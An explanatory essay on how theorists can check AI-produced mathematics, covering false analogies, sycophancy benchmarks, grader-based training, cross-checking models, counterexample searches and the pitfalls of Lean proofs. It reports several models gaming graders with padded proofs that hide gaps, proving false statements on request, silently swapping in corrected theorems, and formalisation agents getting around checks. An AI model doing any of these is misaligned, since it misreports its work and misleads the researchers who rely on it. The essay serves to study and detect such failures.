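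Using more primes on the same grid gives diminishing returns. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer number systems. A number in one of these systems has several complex versions, much as a solution of x² = 2 can be √2 or −√2. With these versions as coordinates, each number becomes a point in a high-dimensional space. The model's arrangement has many pairs of points whose difference has length 1 in every coordinate.

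Keeping only one of the coordinates puts the arrangement in the plane. Different numbers remain different points, and a difference of length 1 in every coordinate still has length 1 in the remaining one. This two-line proof shows that the map preserves the property of interest. The hard part is showing that suitable number systems exist, with enough unit steps and without the points spreading out too far. The argument for this relies on ideas that go back to Golod and Shafarevich, among others, according to Alon, Bloom and colleagues in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

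The nine mathematicians who had checked and shortened the proof included specialists in both combinatorics and number theory, which matters because an expert on only one side of a link may have to take the other side on trust. Other mathematicians could then use the method. OpenAI lists five later papers, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Roughly, that conjecture held that a large set of numbers must have nearly as many different sums or products as its size allows. Results like these are good evidence that a link lets mathematicians transfer theorems and isn't just a coincidence.

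Before the disproof, human experts relied partly on a weaker link, from typical norms (most ways of measuring distance) to ordinary distance. In 2025 Alon, Bucić and Sauermann had proved a bound like Erdős's for typical norms. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison gives this as one reason people widely believed the conjecture. The theorem is correct, but ordinary distance turned out not to be typical.

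Bloom, quoted in Live in the Future, says no human had found the construction because someone had to spend serious time on the problem, bet against Erdős, think of using general number fields and know enough of the relevant theory. Familiarity with many fields helped the model here, as it had helped GPT-5 connect nonlinear quantum mechanics to an obscure formulation of field theory. A model's breadth makes an interesting link more likely, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether the link is correct.

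### Questions that separate the two kinds

A theorist can learn a lot about a proposed link before checking a long proof:

- What corresponds to what? The model should list each object beside its counterpart and state what each one depends on. In the free energy example, one column would have beliefs about past data where the other has plans for the future.
- Which theorem is supposed to carry over, and in which direction? If there isn't one, the link is an analogy. It may still suggest something worth trying, but nobody should cite it as a reason to believe a result.
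- Does each hypothesis hold on the new side, including for approximations? "The agent's data are independent" is easy to question once someone has written it down.
- Does the argument use whatever causes the problem? Oppenheim noticed that entanglement played no role in GPT-5's condition, although it is essential to the known conflict with relativity.
- Does the link give the right answer where people already know it? A linear theory that joins distant points and Weinberg's local theory are enough to show that Hsu's condition doesn't track nonlinearity.
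- Can anyone confirm the conclusion without the link? A sceptic can ignore where the unit distance construction came from and check that the points are the right distance apart. A claim that one kind of agent inherits a theorem about another usually has no such independent check, so everything depends on the proof that the map preserves the right property.

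## Why do wrong derivations look right, and which checks expose them?

Several of the errors described so far got past a check that should have caught them. Aletheia's own check passed 137 fundamentally flawed answers to Erdős problems, and a physics journal's referees accepted Hsu's paper. Reviewers miss errors in people's work too, but the way companies train models gives some reason to expect that the errors left in a model's proof will be unusually hard to see. This affects which checks are worth a theorist's time.

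### Why errors might gather where reviewers are weak

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) imagine AI agents doing a growing share of alignment research while people use the results to judge whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. They argue that even if no agent tried to sabotage the work, it would contain serious errors that nobody noticed, and that these would be harder to find than the errors in human research.

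One reason wrong derivations look right is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback teaches a model to produce work that people approve of. Where people judge badly, this rewards work that only looks right, and the errors that remain are the ones people don't spot.

They also expect "alien" mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a test file scheming_test.py and so reveal the subject of the test to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer is unlikely to look for it. Agents that share weights and training data will also tend to make the same mistakes. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe are much weaker evidence if all ten rest on one doubtful assumption.

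The argument is mainly about fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, such as judging what an experiment implies about a future system. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a theorem as an example of a crisp task, where experts reliably agree on the answer. That description fits a Lean proof of an agreed statement. A ten-page informal proof is crisp only in principle. It is either valid or not, but a reader can misjudge it, and a model can learn to write proofs that convince readers even when they are invalid.

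Part of the reason wrong derivations look right is that review filters out the errors that are easy to see, which happens even without training. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 50 are right, 40 have errors that a reviewer always sees, and 10 have errors that the reviewer sees one time in ten. After one review, 50 right proofs and about 9 wrong ones remain. A second reading by the same reviewer will catch about one of the nine. Training on the reviewer's approval makes this worse if it turns some of the 40 visible errors into hidden ones instead of removing them.

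### A model that learned to please its grader

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from the Chinese company MiniMax, which used reinforcement learning to train its M2 model to write olympiad proofs. The model wrote proofs, another language model graded them against a marking scheme, and the training made proofs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The scores rose for several hundred rounds and nothing looked wrong. Over the same period, the proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and most came to follow one template, with numbered steps and a "Verification" section, whether or not it suited the problem. Phrases such as "it can be shown" began to appear in place of the hard part of the argument. The grader rarely flagged these gaps because the surrounding text was correct and contained the key terms from the marking scheme.

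MiniMax's post about *MaxProof* also compares the grader's marks with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that the grader marked high but the scorer marked low rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during the run.

A closer audit covered 30 proofs that the grader had scored as near perfect. According to an online summary of the paper, *MaxProof*, an "expert judge" found 17% of them correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect, or five, 15 and ten proofs. "Expert judge" could mean a person or a model. *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), a podcast, says the judge was a human expert, but its script is AI-written, so this is weak confirmation. If the 30 were a random sample, the true share of fully correct proofs among those the grader scored as near perfect could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%.

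The 8% is a share of all the proofs, while the audit's 33% is a share of only those with top marks. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of all the proofs got top marks. Both were measured after a long period of training against one weak grader, so neither is an error rate for models in general.

For the next model, MiniMax used three judges and kept only the lowest score. Two judges had the marking scheme, and the third looked for errors without it. The company accepted that this would reject some good proofs. Wrongly rejecting a proof wastes one attempt, while wrongly accepting one trains the model to repeat the mistake. A theorist deciding whether to build on a lemma is in a similar position, since a false lemma can waste months and another attempt at a proof takes very little effort.

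First Proof's referees found the same pattern in stronger models, with careful routine steps around a gap at the hardest point. The cause may have been different, but the pattern is still a reason for theorists to start by checking the step that the whole result depends on, however well the rest reads.

### Are better models harder to catch?

The evidence is mixed on whether errors become harder to find as models improve, as we would expect if optimisation pressure were the only factor. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that when a fixed set of tests decides whether a program is correct, wrong programs by stronger models pass more often. When the checker gives a score instead, the effect disappears once the pass mark is set separately for each model so that 90% of its correct answers pass, because the checker had been giving stronger models higher scores for right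 and wrong answers alike.

Human readers probably make a similar mistake. Someone who learned in 2025 that careful treatment of edge cases was a good sign will trust a newer model's proofs too much if it treats edge cases carefully even in its wrong proofs. They can correct for this by reading a few of the new model's proofs that they already know to be right or wrong.

Language models also differ widely as graders. *QEDBench* compares their marks with those of expert mathematicians on more than 1,300 proofs at roughly late-undergraduate or early-graduate level. The mathematicians spent over 1,000 hours on the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient grader the paper singles out, had a false-positive rate of 74.8% on flawed proofs.

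Other models grade proofs far better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models' mathematics. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-5.4's marks for three models' proofs were all within one percentage point of the final marks after human review. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, when the final mark was 47.0%. The human reviewers worked from solutions that models had already graded, which may have brought the marks slightly closer together. Olympiad problems also have known solutions, unlike a theorist's new lemma.

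The evidence that models make mistakes people wouldn't make is mostly anecdotal. In one example, a proof from Pixton's model relied on the claim that half of any even number is odd. Nobody who could write the rest of that proof would write that line, so an expert reader might skim it. In another, ChatGPT cited a theorem that Guth never proved. But many of the errors in earlier sections are ones people also make, such as using a rule without its finiteness condition. People wrote the false proof about natural latents without a model's help.

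Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss a larger share of the errors in models' work than in people's. Someone could test this by giving reviewers a mixture of the two without saying which is which. Until then, it makes sense to check even the easy lines and the citations, which takes little time and can catch mistakes a person would be unlikely to make.

### Proving whatever the user asks for

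Sycophancy also causes convincing errors. Models often try to prove what someone has asked them to prove, even if it is false. Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss this cause, but it has better evidence than what they do discuss.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested it with 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini turned each problem into a false statement that would look plausible to someone who hadn't seen the solution, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined the results and discarded the bad ones. One original problem is to find all functions on very large integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The false version is to prove that some function other than the zero function satisfies the equation.

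The researchers then asked ten models to prove the false statements. GPT-5 did best but still produced a "proof" 29% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. A panel of three GPT-5-mini calls sorted the answers and agreed with human labels in 95% of the cases the researchers checked.

GPT-5 was much more likely to go along with the false version of a proof problem when it couldn't solve the original. It did so 47.7% of the time in those cases, compared with 21.5% when it could solve the original. This is bad news for research, because people tend to ask for help with the problems that are hardest to check. Inability doesn't explain all of these failures, since GPT-5 sometimes "proved" the false version even when it could prove the original.

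BrokenArXiv, part of MathArena, applies the idea to research. It contains 87 false statements made by altering the abstracts of papers from February to April 2026, for example by reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the paper disproves. A model succeeds if it says the statement is false or says it can't prove the statement, so higher scores are better, unlike on BrokenMath.

| Model | Score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad | Score on BrokenArXiv |
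|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally good at proving true statements, but GPT-5.4 was more than twice as likely to claim it had proved a false one. A high score on proof problems is therefore little help in predicting how a model will treat a false conjecture.

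These scores date from May 2026. Later models may do much better, given how much changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't write a program to test a few cases, which many researchers would have them do. Still, GPT-5.5 claimed to prove 28% of the false statements, and a theorist's conjectures can easily be false.

Flattery of the user may be only part of what is called sycophancy. Models also seem to trust any statement already in the conversation too readily. Petrov and colleagues asked a model to invent a theorem, secretly replaced its answer with a false theorem from their collection, and asked for a proof. Models accepted the false theorem even more often when it appeared to be their own than when it came from a user, by up to 15.6 percentage points. A theorist who asks for a conjecture and then for its proof in the same chat creates the same situation.

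### When a second model helps

How much it helps to have a second model check a derivation depends on how often it accepts the errors that the first model missed. This can be very different from how often it accepts errors in general.

There is good evidence that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of overlap in GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. All four got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong, but the sample was too small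 to show much about how often they gave the same wrong answer.

A proof can go wrong in far more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question, so two models are less likely to write the same wrong proof by chance. But a model reviewing a proof can miss an error it wouldn't have made itself. In *MaxProof*, for example, MiniMax had to tell its checker to separate what was written in the proof from what the checker had worked out, because otherwise it would fill in the gaps and then approve the completed proof. The company says this instruction brought some of its largest gains.

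*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, measured how much a second checker reduces false accepts. It tested three differently trained versions of one model on 300 proofs. The first version judged each proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight judgments gave full marks. It still accepted eight incorrect proofs, a false-accept rate of 4.5%. Adding eight judgments from the second version removed six of these proofs and cut the rate to 1.1%. Adding the more lenient third version instead would have removed only two.

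A second model helped a great deal, even though it was closely related to the first, because it was strict and missed different errors. Repeating the check helped less, since the eight bad proofs had already passed eight readings. The combined panel accepted 25 proofs, and an independent jury gave 23 of them full marks. The other two had received full marks in all 24 judgments by the three versions, so no voting rule could have caught them, and anyone who saw those marks would have been very confident in the proofs.

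A model from another developer should in principle have less in common with the first, but there is little evidence that this helps with proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system in First Proof's second round was built on ChatGPT and could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. It scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT alone, and it also used more computation, so the other developers' models may not explain the improvement.

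Two models can also make the same mistake because they were given the same prompt. If the prompt contains a wrong definition or presents the lemma as already known, checking with a model from another company won't help.

### Two checks on a false lemma

A theorist can do some useful checks without another model. This invented example uses the notation of the natural latents theorem, where I(X;Y|V) is the dependence between X and Y that remains after conditioning on V.

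*Lemma. Suppose I(X;Y|V) = 0, and let U be a further variable that is independent of X and also independent of Y. Then I(X;Y|V,U) = 0.*

*Proof. V already explains all the dependence between X and Y. Learning U as well can only reduce what is left, so I(X;Y|V,U) ≤ I(X;Y|V) = 0. Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Y|V,U) = 0.*

The lemma would be useful because it would let someone add a harmless-looking detail to a latent without invalidating it. Its proof is also close to a true result, which is that extra information never increases the average uncertainty about X. It is easy to miss that extra information can still increase the dependence between X and Y.

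One check is to drop an assumption and see whether the proof still goes through. This proof never uses the assumption about U, so if it were valid, it would work for any U. Let X and Y be independent rolls of a die, let V be a constant, and let U = X + Y. Then I(X;Y|V) = 0. But someone who knows that the total is 7 and that the first roll is 3 also knows that the second is 4. X and Y are therefore dependent given U, so the proof must be wrong.

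The lemma might still be true, because the total isn't independent of either die (a total of 12 means both are sixes), and a better proof might use the independence assumption. The next check is to try the smallest case. Let X and Y be fair coins, let V be a constant again, and let U record whether the coins match. U is independent of each coin, since a match is equally likely whether X is heads or tails. But given U, either coin determines the other, so I(X;Y|V,U) is 1 bit and the lemma is false.

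The claim becomes true if U is independent of the pair (X,Y) given V. The two versions sound nearly the same in words, "U gives no information about X or Y" and "U gives no information about X and Y together", so a model or a tired person could easily mistake one for the other.

### What each check can miss

Small cases are a good first check because they take little work and a single failure disproves the result. Extreme cases, such as no noise, two identical variables or one almost certain outcome, are just as useful. The counterexamples to the resampling lemma had one almost certain outcome. But small cases miss errors that appear only at larger sizes. For example, tests with two observables could not have shown that the later generalisation of the natural latents theorem covered the wrong kind of latent.

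Dropping an assumption can expose a wrong proof if the argument still goes through without an assumption the result needs. This check doesn't catch a proof that uses the assumption incorrectly. Sometimes the assumption really is unnecessary, and then the theorist has a stronger theorem. The check works best when the theorist already knows an example where the result fails without the assumption, as with the dice.

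A numerical search for counterexamples can check far more cases than a person can, and a model can write the code in minutes. But a random search would do badly on the lemma above, because randomly chosen probabilities almost never make U exactly independent of X. A program that skips cases where the assumptions fail would skip nearly everything and report no counterexample. A search over distributions whose probabilities are all multiples of a quarter would quickly find the coin counterexample.

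Any search for counterexamples is worth running first on a similar claim that is known to be false. If the search finds no counterexample to that claim, then finding none to the new claim is little evidence that the new claim is true. This test would also have exposed the script in the natural latents discussion that printed a success message regardless of its results. When a search does report a counterexample, the theorist should repeat the calculation with higher precision before attributing the result to rounding error.

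Having a model derive the result again, without seeing the first derivation, is a good way to catch slips and wrong turns. The new chat should contain the definitions and an open question, such as "how does I(X;Y|V,U) compare with I(X;Y|V)?" It should leave out the lemma, because BrokenMath suggests that a model shown the lemma will lean towards proving it. If the two derivations disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a misconception.

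Letting the model settle such a disagreement by itself is a mistake. Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer each false problem four times and choose its own best answer. This lowered its rate of false proofs by 5.4 points, but a perfect choice among the same four answers would have lowered it by more than twice as much. In many cases, the model chose a false proof even though one of its other answers had avoided it. When three answers give a proof and one raises an objection, a theorist should therefore read the objection first.

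Asking a model to refute a lemma makes good use of its tendency to give users what they ask for. A real counterexample, like the one Claude found to the stronger version of the natural latents theorem, settles the question. The model may well invent a false one because the user asked, but ruling it out normally takes only a few minutes. A failure to find a counterexample is harder to interpret, because the lemma might be true or the model might have stopped searching too soon.

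A milder version is to tell the model to check that the statement is true before proving it. This cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate on BrokenMath by 34 points, or about half, though no model's rate fell to zero. Much of the improvement came from answers that corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version. That is better than a false proof, but a user who doesn't compare the theorem at the top of the answer with the one they asked about will wrongly believe the original was proved. Asking models how confident they were helped much less. Choosing the most or least confident of 16 answers lowered the rate by 6.4 points at best, and in some cases left it unchanged or raised it.

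A reviewing model, whether from the same developer or another, should have to quote the first wrong line in a proof and explain the error. MiniMax trained its checker this way, with 70% of the reward for describing the errors and 30% for the overall verdict, because a model can learn to guess the verdict from a proof's style. If the reviewer finds no errors, a theorist can ask it to write out in full the step the proof covers most briefly, and read that step themselves.

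## What does a proof checked in Lean establish, and how can it mislead?

Lean checks every step of a proof, so a phrase like "standard arguments" can't hide a gap at the hardest point, as it often does in models' informal proofs. When Lean accepts a theorem, the conclusion almost certainly follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Most of the remaining risk is that the theorist had different definitions or assumptions in mind.

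### From a definition to an accepted proof

Suppose a theorist wants Lean to check the toy theorem about n independent reviewers. The work has three stages:

1. The theorist or a model writes the definitions. Lean checks only that a definition is well formed, for example that it doesn't compare a number with a set.
2. The statement lists the assumptions, such as the independence of the reviewers, and then the conclusion.
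3. The proof usually consists of short commands, such as "simplify this expression" or "apply that lemma", which Lean expands for the kernel to check. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel's job is much like checking that a program meant to return a whole number really does return one.

The kernel looks only at the finished proof, so it makes no difference whether an expert or a model wrote the commands.

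People working on a long proof often write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet. Lean accepts the rest of the file with a warning, so they can test the outline first. In the usual editor, two blue ticks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the ticks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma that contains a "sorry".

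A user can find these gaps by having Lean list every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. A missing step appears in the list as an axiom called sorryAx. Three other axioms are standard. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets people treat related objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as the same object. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without saying how.

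Any other axiom is one the person or model added, and the proof establishes the theorem only if that axiom is true. If the added axioms contradict each other, Lean can prove anything from them, including 0 = 1.

### What Comparator adds

Checking the list of axioms is enough to catch honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks for proofs that might be malicious, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. A Lean file is also a program, so it can change how Lean reads later lines or run commands on the user's computer.

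Comparator deals with this by separating the statement from the proof. The user writes the statement in a trusted file called the challenge. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which isolates the code from the rest of the machine, and exports the proof as plain data. It then runs this data through the kernel outside the sandbox and checks that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge, so the check fails if a model has changed the statement.

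A person still has to read the challenge and every definition it uses that isn't in a trusted library such as Mathlib. This is sometimes quick. In July 2026 a mathematician sent Kevin Buzzard a 12-page document in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics by AI, and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file written by Claude Fable. According to *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on Buzzard's Xena Project blog, he needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it was the right statement, and that the proof compiled.

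Other statements take far longer to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard writes that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully.

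He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because the theorem claims that its list is complete. If a definition described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. A new definition of trust or deception has no famous theorem that would fail if the definition were wrong, so somebody has to read it to check that it is right.

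Reading formal proofs is becoming slower than writing them. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

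### How a valid proof can prove the wrong thing

Mismatches between a paper and its Lean file are quite common. OpenAI's October 2026 release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and the Xena Project reports that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

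Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a smaller audit of the 26 Lean files behind one website's mathematical claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. The site's owner was checking their own work and had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

Some mistakes in a formal statement come to light because they make the statement false, and so impossible to prove. Buzzard gives the example of someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) looks for such mistakes by having agents try to prove or refute each formal statement from a textbook. If they find a counterexample, the statement goes back for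 someone to find out what went wrong in the translation.

A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove gives no such warning, because the proof still goes through. Contradictory assumptions are the extreme case. Suppose the theorem about reviewers assumes that every reviewer catches every error, and also that one of them misses an error. No panel can satisfy both assumptions, so any conclusion can be proved from them. These assumptions are part of the theorem's statement, so they don't appear in the list of axioms. A theorist can guard against this by asking for a Lean proof that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions.

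An extra assumption can also be consistent but cover most of what needed to be proved. This is fine if the assumption is explicit in the statement. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalized OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, but assumed a theorem from number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Buzzard and a colleague read the statement and confirmed that it was exactly this conditional result. A month later, an OpenAI employee used Sol to produce a 1.2-million-line proof without the assumption. The danger is an assumption that nobody mentions, like some of those Demski worried about in Claude's Lean proofs.

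Language models do take such shortcuts. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which thousands of agents translated 26 textbooks into Lean. It became a contest between agents that tried to get around the checks and agents that reviewed them. The paper warns that an agent may prove a theorem only for the integers modulo a prime when the book states it for all groups, or write a definition that already includes what the book proves as a theorem. In alignment theory, the second shortcut would be like defining a trustworthy AI as one whose advice people should follow, and then proving that people should follow the advice of trustworthy AIs.

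To catch these problems, Rammal and colleagues had a program trace everything each theorem depended on and flag patterns such as hidden assumptions and empty definitions. Three language models then graded each statement against the book. This is much better than checking only that the files compile, but the grading models could misread a definition in the same way as the model that wrote it.

### A constructed example: an infinite error that becomes zero

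This example is constructed, although the conventions in it are those of Lean and Mathlib. A theorist wants to show that a simple distribution Q is a good substitute for the true distribution P, and measures the error by the KL divergence D(P‖Q). Let P be a fair coin, (1/2, 1/2), and let Q be a coin that always lands heads, (1, 0). Then

D(P‖Q) = ½ log₂(½ ÷ 1) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ 0) = ∞.

The error is infinite because Q gives no probability to tails, which happens half the time.

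Mathlib's KL divergence, klDiv, takes values in the non-negative real numbers together with infinity, and it is correctly infinite for these two coins. A problem arises when someone converts that value to an ordinary real number, perhaps to subtract it from something. The conversion function, toReal, must return a real number for every input, and it returns 0 for infinity. Lean's users follow many conventions like this. For example, dividing by zero also gives 0, and theorems that need to exclude that case include a hypothesis that the divisor is nonzero.

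Suppose the formal statement is toReal(klDiv P Q) ≤ ε, a bound on the converted error. For the two coins the left side is 0, so the worst possible approximation satisfies the bound for every tolerance ε, including zero.

A model could then prove that for every P with finitely many outcomes, there is a Q that puts all its probability on a single outcome and has a converted error of 0. This sounds impressive because it seems to mean that anyone can replace an uncertain world with a certain one without error. The proof takes two lines, because any Q that always gives the same outcome works. If P always gives that outcome too, the error is zero. Otherwise the error is infinite, and the conversion turns it into 0.

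The proof would pass every check described so far. It contains no `sorry` and needs no unusual axioms, and every kernel would accept it because the formal theorem is true. Comparator would accept it too if the challenge file contained the same conversion.

Writing the formula out by hand with real numbers doesn't help. In Lean, ½ ÷ 0 and the logarithm of 0 are both 0, so the term for tails vanishes. The total is −½ bit, which is impossible for a KL divergence but still satisfies any nonnegative upper bound.

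The simplest repair is to leave klDiv unconverted and compare it with ε directly, since an infinite divergence then exceeds any tolerance. If the theorist needs a real number, the theorem can instead assume that Q gives nonzero probability to every outcome that P does, which makes the divergence finite when there are finitely many outcomes.

The theorist would find the problem by trying the definition on the two coins before proving anything, because they expect an enormous error and would get zero. The test has to compute D(P‖Q), because D(Q‖P) is 1 bit for the same coins and the conversion handles that correctly.

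Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a similar error into a Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The Lean version required only that the sum of the two primes minus the even number be zero, so 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels accepted the proof. Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers, and the pair was a real solution only for 6. The experiment doesn't measure how often models make this mistake by accident, but it confirms that adding more kernels doesn't prevent it.

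### The prose that comes with a Lean proof

Even when the formal statement is faithful to the paper's, Lean may not have checked the paper's argument. A model translating an informal proof only has to find some proof that Lean accepts. If a step in the paper is wrong, the model may prove the result another way without reporting the change.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of a result OpenAI announced in September 2026 doesn't correspond to the prose proof. The result is that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. When the two proofs differ, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem if its formal statement is faithful to the intended one, but it isn't evidence that the written explanation is right. This matters to alignment theorists, who often want to know why a result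 holds so that they can adapt it to other cases.

They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every piece of mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, and a theorist working with one theorem can usually remove the ambiguity by saying what they meant.

Formalization can also expose a mistake in the prose, as happened to Buzzard in July 2026. He wanted a Lean version of the theory of finite flat group schemes, which he needed for his formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He had Fable and ChatGPT write an exposition together from some classic papers, then passed their notes to Logos, a team developing a formalization tool.

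The next day, the team told Buzzard that one claim in the notes was false and that the tool had found an explicit counterexample. The models had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard, an expert in the subject, had missed the error when he read the notes. He was impressed that the tool had proved the argument wrong instead of just reporting trouble following it. He could then correct the notes.

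The tool could catch this error because the false claim was precise and involved objects with standard definitions. If the models had instead written a poor definition and reasoned correctly from it, the formalization would have succeeded.

### A verified proof built on poor definitions

*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes a project from spring 2026 in which definitions were the main problem. Ilin and Nugent wanted a Lean proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. They wrote the statement by hand, using only Mathlib's definitions so that the agent, Claude Code, couldn't make the theorem trivial by inventing its own. Then they gave the agent a textbook proof to follow.

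After nine days, the agent had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`. Ilin and Nugent call this remarkable and say it wasn't possible a year earlier. One of them, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code to see whether anybody could build on it.

The agent had made 62 definitions, and the reviewer thought that only one was done correctly. One definition only saved a single character of typing. Another duplicated something in Mathlib, under a name that referred to three concepts unrelated to it. Others were much too narrow. For example, the agent defined one construction only for the kind of object in this proof, although mathematicians will want it for several other kinds. It had also tried to prove that x = y, noticed that it needed only "if x = 0 then y = 0", and proved that instead.

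The agent then spent about two weeks responding to the review. It made every specific change the reviewer had asked for, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code. But its definitions didn't noticeably improve, and it rarely found other theorems to generalise by itself.

These faults affect whether anyone can reuse the work, but they don't cast doubt on the theorem, because people wrote the statement and the kernel checked the proof. The study covers only one project, and its one reviewer was a co-author who knew who had written the code. Newer models may do better.

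Still, a theorist who plans a series of results needs definitions that can be reused. If a model defines "latent" or "trust" in whatever way makes the first theorem easiest to prove, the second theorem may need a different definition. Ilin and Nugent warn that moving theorems from a bad definition to a better one can be harder than starting again. They recommend that experts spend their limited time on definitions and statements, and leave narrow repairs to the agent.

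### Faults in Lean itself

Everything above assumes that the kernel works. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The file contained no sorry and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid because it used a kernel bug that would let someone prove any statement, true or false.

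*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour after somebody reported the bug. Comparator had been vulnerable too, because it relied on the same kernel. The file had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both.

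Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the episode weakened the case for independent kernels. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which a separate checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. He compares using a separate checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down.

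De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, since the false proof needed two different bugs at once. Soon afterwards, an OpenAI researcher used a cybersecurity model to search the kernel for more bugs. The model found several, and nanoda caught them all. These bugs were found through a deliberate search rather than through false theorems in circulation, so the result doesn't fully address Paulson's point. It is still good evidence that a second kernel helps, as long as the user keeps both up to date.

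Lean's developers have since made such checks much stronger. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. Under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself is inconsistent. Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the software that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, which relies on different software, and proved that the translation follows the same method.

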